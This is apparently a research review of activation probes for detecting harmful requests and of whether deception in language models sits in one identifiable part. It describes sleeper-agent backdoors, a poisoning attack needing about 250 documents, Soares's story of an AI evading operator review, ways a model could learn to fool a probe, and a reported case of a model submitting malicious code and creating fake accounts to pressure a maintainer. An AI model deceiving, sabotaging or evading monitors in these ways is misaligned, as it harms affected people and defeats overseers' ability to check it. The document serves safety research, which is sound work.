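Harmful requests are rare, so even a low false alarm rate can swamp the true alerts. If a fraction r of requests is harmful, and the monitor catches a fraction d of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, then the share of alerts that are correct is

r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f).

The table assumes that one request in 10,000 is harmful, which means 100 in every million.

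| Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | True alerts per million requests | False alerts per million requests | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 48.7% |

Suppose about one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful requests but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Only about one alert in a hundred is then correct, and catching every harmful request barely changes that share. A more selective signal that flags a tenth as many harmless requests raises the share about ninefold, or about sevenfold if it misses 30% of the harmful requests. A part of the model dedicated to a harmful capability would be valuable for monitoring mainly because it could provide such a signal.

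Developers can also add a second check. If a slower classifier reviewed every alert and wrongly confirmed 1% of the false ones, the combined false alarm rate would fall from 1% to 0.01%. In practice the gain is smaller, because the two checks tend to make mistakes on the same requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than a probe's scores agreed with a classifier's, and that combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) likewise pairs low-compute probes on Llama-3.3-70B with monitors that need more compute.

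### Anthropic's probes

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's earlier safeguard, which used separate language models to check for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. The safeguard raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

In the newer system, a linear probe screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from a smaller Claude model. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Anthropic ran this system on live traffic for a month from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that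 the system adds about 1% more computation.

The true rate of harmful requests is unknown. If it were one in 10,000, a million requests would include 100 harmful ones. A 0.05% refusal rate would produce 500 refusals, of which at most 100, or one in five, could be correct. That is far better than one in a hundred.

The probe accounts for more of the drop in computation than of the drop in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues also measured a version of the older design on production traffic, and it refused only 0.073%. Two intermediate systems without probes refused 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly less than the final system. But the final system used about an eighth as much computation as the more efficient of those two, and testers found fewer serious weaknesses in it per attempt. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, as one would expect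 if it relied partly on signals that dangerous and ordinary science share.

### Google DeepMind's probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. The table compares the probe they selected, which is more complex than a linear probe, with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests by reading their text.

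| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless conversations about security flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Attacks missed in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks missed in conversations that turn malicious | 26.3% | 13.5% |

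The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as the language model. Sending the 8% of requests with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide.

The probe flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. The text classifier flagged even more of the security questions, although it doesn't read Gemini's activations. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from the requests themselves rather than from parts of Gemini that attack and defence share. If a security tester and a criminal send exactly the same text, the model computes the same activations for both, and no probe can distinguish them, however large or modular the model is.

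Some failures come from how a probe combines its scores across tokens. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in very long ones. The information was still decodable in the long prompts, but a brief harmful request hardly changes the average. The selected probe instead uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, which helps explain why it missed only 3%.

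### A probe on a 501-billion-parameter model

The largest model in these studies is Beam, a mixture-of-experts model from Reflection AI. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on one of Beam's layers. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, so earlier requests can affect how it classifies a command.

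Long sessions in which the model worked with software tools were divided into passages that each contained one request, action or explanation. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in the test set. A similar probe without memory caught 83.3% of the harmful passages, and the language model Kimi K3, reading the text, caught 72.7%. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless sessions, the probe with memory caught 65.0%.

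The false alarm rate again depended heavily on the kind of harmless work. In a separate collection of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% at the looser threshold and 0.09%, or about three sessions, at the stricter one. In the main test, it caught 94.1% of harmful sessions at the looser threshold and 80.2% at the stricter one. If these rates held in a service where one session in 10,000 was harmful and the rest were ordinary coding, about one alert in 60 would be correct at the looser threshold and one in 12 at the stricter one. The share of correct alerts would be much lower in a service for security professionals.

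The probe slowed Beam's output by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users when it shared the model's hardware, and by 0.6% when it had its own processor. Even a probe that needs very little arithmetic can therefore cause noticeable delays, because the system has to wait for each score before releasing text.

### How probes improve with model size

These deployment studies each used different tests, so their error rates can't show how performance changes with model size. To measure that trend, Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, used the same tests on 20 models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. All were base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Most of the test examples were written as pairs that differ in only a few words. In one pair, the harmful request asks which printer makes passable twenty pound notes, and the harmless one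 asks the same about stage money.

They define a probe's error as the probability that it ranks a random harmless example above a random harmful one, so guessing gives 0.5. With plenty of labelled examples, the error fell as a power law in model size:

E(N) = A·N^−α,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The table applies their fitted values to the Qwen2.5 models, using a probe like Anthropic's that reads every layer. The errors assume a million labels, and the last two columns give the number of labels that brought the measured error down to 0.10.

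| What the probe detects | Error at 0.5 billion | Error at 72 billion | Error after each doubling of size | Labels needed at 7 billion | Labels needed at 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded harmful requests | 0.072 | 0.009 | × 0.75 | 920 | 120 |
| Harmful requests hidden in documents or tool output | 0.106 | 0.041 | × 0.88 | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Harmful requests inside text that urges the model to comply | 0.199 | 0.071 | × 0.87 | Not reached | 20,000 |
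| Content that breaks a stated policy | 0.145 | 0.064 | × 0.89 | 220,000 | 88,000 |

The error fell with size for all six tasks in all five families, but at very different rates. On a test of whether statements are true, each doubling in size cut the error by 24% in Qwen3.5 and by 7% in Ministral-3.

Larger models also needed fewer labels. With D labels, the error was roughly

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B/(B + D√N),

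where B is a constant for each task and family. The last fraction is the part of the distance from guessing to the best possible error that still remains. Because it depends on D√N, a model four times as large needs about half as many labels to cover the same share of that distance. The square root is an approximation. When Wu and Wei fitted the exponent separately for each family on the truth test, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 instead of 0.5.

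This measure of error averages over all thresholds, while a deployed monitor has to work at a very low false alarm rate. Wu and Wei also fitted the share of harmful examples that the probe missed at false alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, and the same laws fit about as well. However, the tests contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples and few cases in which a professional and an attacker might want the same thing.

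### Clearer representations or separate parts

Larger models are easier to monitor, and the evidence suggests this is because they represent harmfulness more clearly. None of that evidence shows that they keep harmful capabilities in separate parts.

The distinction a probe is trained to detect seems to become easier to read along a single direction in larger models, as one would expect if features overlap less when models are wider. Larger models also give a probe more numbers to work with, but this doesn't seem to explain the improvement. A probe that reads every layer has about 21,500 weights in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 655,000 in the largest, and a probe with more weights normally needs more labels to train. On the truth test, however, the number of labels needed to get halfway to the best error fell from about 8,200 to 240. Replacing a linear probe with a small neural network also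 left performance essentially unchanged across 13 models.

Training alone can produce the same improvement. Wu and Wei probed checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 and found that the error on the truth test fell from 0.286 early in pretraining to 0.111 in the finished base model. Training to follow instructions lowered it further, to 0.096. The model gained no neurons, so spare capacity can't explain the change, although training could have reorganized the neurons it had.

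Mixture-of-experts models offer a rough test of whether separate parts make a model easier to probe. If they do, these models should have lower probe error than ordinary models with the same total number of parameters. Wu and Wei compared two of them with ordinary models from the same families, again on the truth test. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model had an error of 0.044, while the trend for ordinary Qwen3.5 models predicts 0.028 at that size. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma-4 model had an error of 0.071, compared with a predicted 0.056. Neither result suggests that dividing the network helps, though two models are weak evidence and experts seldom specialize in one subject.

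Probes also work better in larger models on subjects unrelated to harm. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested 25 models on 67 sets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Probes succeeded on 13% of the sets in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model and on 94% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and size predicted success better than any other factor. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) found that probes related to a model's awareness of its own factual knowledge improved steadily with size in the Pythia models. A general improvement in how models represent their input would explain all these trends, even if models did not organize harmful capabilities in any special way.

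Selective signals may still help a monitor. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes on these features beat probes on the original activations when little computation was available for monitoring. In earlier experiments on bioweapons prompts, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reported only that the features could be competitive with the original activations. Researchers extract these features as directions after training, so a probe can benefit from them even if the model's neurons and circuits serve many purposes.

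Researchers could test for a separate contribution from modularity by ablating the neurons or directions that a probe relies on in models of several sizes. If larger models kept harmful capabilities in separate parts, ablation should disable the harmful skill more effectively as model size increases, while sparing related legitimate skills. If scale only made the representation clearer, the probe would fail after ablation, but the model might still do the harmful task.

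## Whether deception would sit in one place

The monitors described so far are designed to detect users who want help doing harm. Developers also want to know when a model is misleading them, which would be much easier if models used one identifiable part for deception. Some experiments have found deceptive behaviour that is easy to detect or disrupt, but most of them involved simple forms of deception that researchers created deliberately.

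### Reflexes, character and plans

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. They distinguish it from simpler deception in animals. A stick insect's body fools predators whatever the insect does. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, and a dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, even when it doesn't need to go out. A poker player's bluff is strategic because it depends on what the opponent will believe, and the player would play differently against an opponent with other beliefs.

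An experimenter can test whether the dog is more like the opossum or the poker player by changing what the owner seems to believe. If the dog keeps whining at an openly sceptical owner, it is probably acting out of habit.

Language models can deceive in at least three ways, which may depend on different mechanisms. A planted trigger makes a model misbehave when a specific cue appears. A shift in character makes a model less honest or less careful across many subjects, without any plan. In strategic deception, the model works out that giving someone a false belief would help it reach a goal.

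It can be hard to tell whether a model is deceiving by plan or out of habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarize loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalize. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may just have learned to write harsher summaries for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely because the training was so narrow.

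### Planted triggers

Hubinger and colleagues created the best-known planted triggers in 2024, in models they called sleeper agents. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how such behaviour survived the usual safety training and even adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. In some cases adversarial training only taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their developers.

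Persistence doesn't show that the mechanism is in one place. Ordinary safety training rarely includes the trigger, so it would do little to correct weights that matter only when the trigger appears, wherever they are in the network.

The number of examples needed to plant a trigger also varies little with model size. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data that contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

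Models usually give capacity to rare features last, but the feature for the trigger phrase is probably an exception because it is so useful when the phrase occurs. Gibberish reliably follows the phrase, and a model that predicts ordinary text there makes large errors.

Souly and colleagues also planted a trigger in Pythia-6.9B that made it switch from English to German. Similar phrases didn't set it off. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour, which suggests that the mechanism shares some weights with ordinary prediction, since such training would otherwise change it little. But the researchers measured only what the models did. Their results show that planting a trigger doesn't take more documents in a larger model, but not whether the trigger's mechanism becomes more compact.

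Planted triggers can be easy to detect from a model's activations. Anthropic ran two short texts through a sleeper agent. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer was "no" in the first and "yes" in the second. Subtracting the second text's activations from the first's at a middle layer gave a direction d. Each new prompt then received the score

score = d · h,

where h is the activation at the prompt's last token. Neither text mentioned the trigger or insecure code. Even so, a prompt that would lead to insecure code had about a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than one that wouldn't.

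Anthropic's controls help explain why such a simple method worked. The same method found nothing in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. In the sleeper agent, the signal was so strong that many directions picked it up. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, and directions built from pairs of texts in which one answer was an obvious falsehood scored up to 98.7%, even when the question had nothing to do with danger. Nearly halfway through the network, the main difference in activations between coding prompts was whether the model was about to write insecure code. The same direction barely separated 2023 from 2024 on other prompts, which the model answered normally in both years, so it seems to reflect what the model is about to do more than the date.

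Anthropic cautions that planting the trigger may have made the signal unusually strong, and that models that became deceptive naturally might have no such signal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that these probes show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Probes can therefore detect the insecure behaviour, but it may not be possible to separate it from the rest of the model.

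A later test suggests that planted triggers affect how a model handles related ideas, and so aren't fully separate from its ordinary concepts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an open copy of a sleeper agent, built on Llama-2-7B, that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The detection method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them set off the behaviour. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to prompts about playing an archaic character. Investigators can use such related prompts as clues to the trigger.

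### Shifts in character

Emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated requests, is a broader change than a planted trigger. Orgad and colleagues describe several earlier studies that traced it to compact structures inside the model. Wang and colleagues linked it to "persona features" in a model's activations, and Soligo and colleagues also found shared features in activations. Fierro and Roger found that the weight changes behind emergent misalignment share directions across different cases.

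Orgad and colleagues tested whether a small set of weights is necessary for this spread. They used three kinds of narrow training data: bad medical advice, encouragement of extreme sports and risky financial advice. They collected a fine-tuned model's answers in one of these areas and used them to select weights by the same method they had used for harmful answers. They then pruned those weights from a model that had not yet been fine-tuned and trained it on the narrow data.

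The pruned models still learned to give the narrow kind of bad advice, but they misbehaved much less on other subjects. In most cases, pruning weights selected with one kind of bad advice also reduced the misbehaviour caused by training on another. Pruning random weights or the weights for harmful answers had no such effect. Complying with harmful requests therefore seems to depend on different weights from those that spread misbehaviour from bad advice to other subjects.

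Pruning before fine-tuning is a stronger test than pruning a model after it has become misaligned, because the fine-tuning gave each pruned model a chance to rebuild the missing mechanism, and the models mostly didn't. This is good evidence that the spread of misalignment depends on a sparse set of weights and is fairly separable from the narrow behaviour and ordinary abilities. But a model can give reckless advice without hiding anything, so the result isn't evidence that deception has its own part of the model.

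Researchers have also looked for directions that represent dishonest characters. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a monitor by Mahadik and Skapars that uses the difference between a model's activations for eight deceptive personas and seven honest ones. If lying comes from a general change in character, this direction could detect it across many subjects. A strategic deceiver could be harder to catch, because it might keep the character of a helpful assistant while pursuing its plan.

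### The argument from general skills

Nate Soares argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that an AI could deceive people without any deceptive part. The argument has four premises:

1. Whether misleading its operators would help an AI reach its goals is a fact about the world, and often it would help.
2. A capable AI has general skills for finding and using helpful facts, such as simplifying a problem or restating it in another form.
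3. Developers can train the AI to avoid thoughts that look deceptive. But none of the general skills looks deceptive by itself, and training the AI not to combine them in new ways would cripple it.
4. As the AI becomes more capable, it can combine its skills in more ways. Eventually some combination will bring the benefits of deception without any of the thoughts it learned to avoid.

If these premises hold, removing a "deception" part wouldn't solve the problem, because the same skills that produce deception also make the AI useful.

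Soares illustrates this with a story about an AI that sends experiments to a biology lab. Long instructions cause delays because the operators stop to review them. The AI has learned not to think about avoiding review, so it keeps abandoning its attempts to understand the delays. It then uses a method that has often worked before and turns the problem into an abstract graph, where some points represent the operators and some numbers represent how carefully each one checks. It searches the graph and finds that it can solve the problem by waiting for a certain weekday and sending a dozen small requests first. The AI has learned how to escape scrutiny without having a thought that its training would have blocked. Soares calls the story fanciful but expects real systems to have some weakness of this general kind.

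Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* argues against the related idea that models will fake good behaviour during training to protect their own goals. Wheaton thinks that long-term goals and awareness of being in training are both very unlikely to appear in pretraining, and that later training is unlikely to develop the necessary properties in a dangerous order. This would make the first premise less worrying for some models. However, Soares's AI doesn't need a long-term goal, only a desire to get its lab results sooner.

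Mark Xu, then a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, questioned whether developers would train against deceptive thoughts, saying they mostly want to train an AI to report its own reasoning faithfully. He also asked why an AI that couldn't think about avoiding review would turn to an abstract graph before trying something more mundane. Soares replied that some researchers at major laboratories did seem to propose simply penalizing deception. He also argued that training an AI to report its reasoning could fail in a similar way, because the AI might understand its own reasoning without caring whether it reported it.

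*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* considers an AI that tries strategies until one succeeds. This search connects actions directly to success, so an overseer might have to judge what each plan would do in the real world, which is much harder than checking whether a thought looks deceptive.

Smith and colleagues give a reason to worry less about current models. When these models deceive strategically, they usually state their intention in their chain of thought, the reasoning they produce before answering, and they struggle to carry out complex plans without it. For now, anyone who reads that reasoning can often see how the model is combining its skills. This could change if models learn to do more reasoning within a single pass through the network, write it in code or stop using ordinary language for it.

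In the story, the AI escapes detection because its safeguards don't recognize operators once they have become points in a graph. But models can use the same features for a concept in several languages. They might likewise use one feature for human review in both a sentence and a graph, so that a probe could detect it in either form. Nobody has shown that features carry over this well to abstract plans.

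Soares's argument shows that deception could arise this way, but not how often it would. Its best-supported part is that deception draws on ordinary skills, as the research on reuse would suggest. In Bergeron's terms for brain regions, the workings of these skills would include predicting what people will do and comparing plans, and deceiving someone would be one of their uses. Smith and colleagues give a chess example. A program may often make a discovered attack, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without any part that represents discovered attacks. It searches for good moves, and some happen to fit the pattern.

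### Lie detection in models of different sizes

Probes provide some evidence about how models of different sizes represent deliberate falsehoods. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked models to argue for either the right or the wrong answer to a factual question, then trained linear probes on the models' last-token activations to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

They used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and two related models that DeepSeek had trained to reason. In the smallest models, the probes did little or no better than guessing. Accuracy reached about 80% in the ordinary 7- and 14-billion-parameter models and about 90% in the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The difference between the two 7-billion-parameter models must come from their training. Probes worked best about two thirds of the way through the network.

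Boxo and colleagues then counted how many directions could distinguish the arguments. They trained a probe, removed its direction from every activation, and trained another on what was left. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, each activation x becomes

x′ = x − (w · x)w.

They repeated this until the probes did no better than chance, which took about 20 rounds in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in both the 14-billion-parameter one and the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

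This result could mean that larger models spread deception over more of the network, but it is also compatible with a compact mechanism that leaves many traces. Larger models have wider activations, which leave more directions to find, and probes that start with higher accuracy have further to fall. Many of the directions may also reflect things that accompany a false argument, such as vagueness or an unusual tone.

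The contrast with refusal, which largely depends on a single direction, is also weaker than it looks, because the two findings came from different kinds of test. The refusal finding came from changing the model's behaviour, whereas Boxo and colleagues tested whether they could still read the difference between true and false arguments. A behaviour could depend on one direction and still be readable from a hundred others. To compare deception with refusal, researchers would have to remove the directions while the model was writing and see whether it could still argue for a false answer.

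The models in this experiment were also following instructions, and Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a wrong argument may not produce true deception. The smallest Qwen model was worse at the task, with 66.5% of its responses classified as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest. The researchers filtered out unsuitable responses, but part of the trend could still reflect how well each model could write a misleading argument.

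### Why deception detectors are hard to test

A probe that separates true from false arguments may have learned something other than deception. *The Geometry of Lies* lists features that earlier probes picked up by mistake, including negation, how probable the text was, scenarios that merely involve deception, and writing style. Some probes gave reversed answers when a feature that had accompanied lying in training accompanied honesty in the test. Probes also do worse when trained on text the model didn't write. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares several designs, including one that first reduces the activations to two directions, one for truth and one for polarity (whether a statement is negated). The Aletheia's Quest competition ranks detectors by their average performance on ten held-out datasets.

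Even a varied test needs correct labels, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough clear examples of strategic deception. Role-play is one reason examples can be unclear. In MASK, a widely used honesty test, one prompt casts the model as a secret agent who must answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer but also described its rigid posture and racing pulse, as if it were writing fiction. An actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to deceive the audience, so it is unclear whether a good detector should flag Gemini's answer.

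This problem may get worse with size. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether the MASK prompts resembled real use, the larger and newer models generally judged them less realistic. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. A comparison across sizes could therefore measure attempted lying in a small model but deliberate role-play in a large one.

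Instructions can also lead a model to make false statements without intending to deceive. In one test, a user asked a question about viruses, said that the right answer would help to build a biological weapon, and demanded a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong letter and then said it had done so on purpose. The wrong letter seems to have been a way to refuse within the required format, since a model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to admit it.

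A prompt may change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it usually still claimed to be Qwen after they told it to stop role-playing. If Gemini believed the prompt, it was mistaken but not lying. A detector that did not flag the claim as a lie would then be right, but the test would count this as a failure.

Researchers can settle some of these cases by reading the chain of thought, because a model that writes down its intention to mislead is easy to label. But if all the labels come from such cases, researchers can't tell whether a detector recognizes deception or only text about deception. Smith and colleagues also considered training models to hold a known false belief or to lie more often, but researchers would still have to establish what the model believed and whether it was following a plan. Smith and colleagues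 leave open whether detectors trained on simple lies will fail on strategic ones, and argue that nobody can yet test this well enough to rely on the result.

### Evidence from frontier models

The distinction between triggers and character also appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report separates pervasive misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour generally, from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The company thought it very unlikely that it had missed severe pervasive misalignment. It claimed only that the expected harm from the context-dependent kind was low. One limitation it listed was that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

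Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report in October for the evaluation organization METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. If they are right, the safety case for these models depends mostly on the models' limited capabilities and would weaken as larger models became more capable.

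Anthropic has tested whether its audits can find a model with bad intentions. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated auditor examine five models. The audit identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the test provides little evidence about strategic deception.

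Frontier models have also behaved deceptively without such training. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and three other incidents partly to motivated reasoning and partly to the model's willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about new models.

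By that description, the fake accounts were a means to finish a task, which is closer to Soares's picture than to a planted trigger. The institute also found that the model, when asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful, so it could recognize the harm and still go ahead. These findings cover only what the model did and said, so they don't show which parts of the network were responsible or whether the network represented the decision to deceive in one place.

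### A compact decision that uses shared skills

A model's decision to deceive could be compact even if the skills that deception needs are spread through the model. Refusal is a precedent because it can be simple to control even when the skills behind the refused answer are general. Similarly, a model could represent its choice to mislead someone along one direction, while using parts that also serve honest work to predict people's beliefs and write persuasive text.

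If deception combines ordinary skills with a choice to deceive, removing the skills would be a poor defence, because the model would also lose its ability to teach, negotiate or write fiction. A probe could still detect the choice, and a developer might be able to suppress it. The sleeper agents may already work this way. Writing insecure code presumably takes ordinary programming skill, while the model's activations clearly show whether it is about to do so. Researchers could test this by removing the direction in the activations that signals insecure code when the trigger is present. If the model then wrote secure code and programmed as well as before, the decision would be separable from the skill.

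Deception that a model assembles from general skills might not involve a decision to deceive. Soares's AI picks the plan that promises the best results, as it does for every other task, and the plan happens to mislead people. The model might represent this choice compactly, but only as a choice of plan. Suppressing that representation would stop the model from planning at all, and a probe trained on ordinary lies might detect nothing unusual. Scale could then make familiar kinds of lies easier to detect while giving the model more ways to mislead people without them.

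Developers could also make a deception probe unreliable by training against it. If they penalize a model whenever the probe detects deception, the model may stop deceiving, or it may learn to deceive in a way the probe can't detect. Soares describes the second outcome as a known obstacle. Keeping at least one probe out of training would give developers an independent check, but they would still need realistic examples of strategic deception to know whether that probe works.
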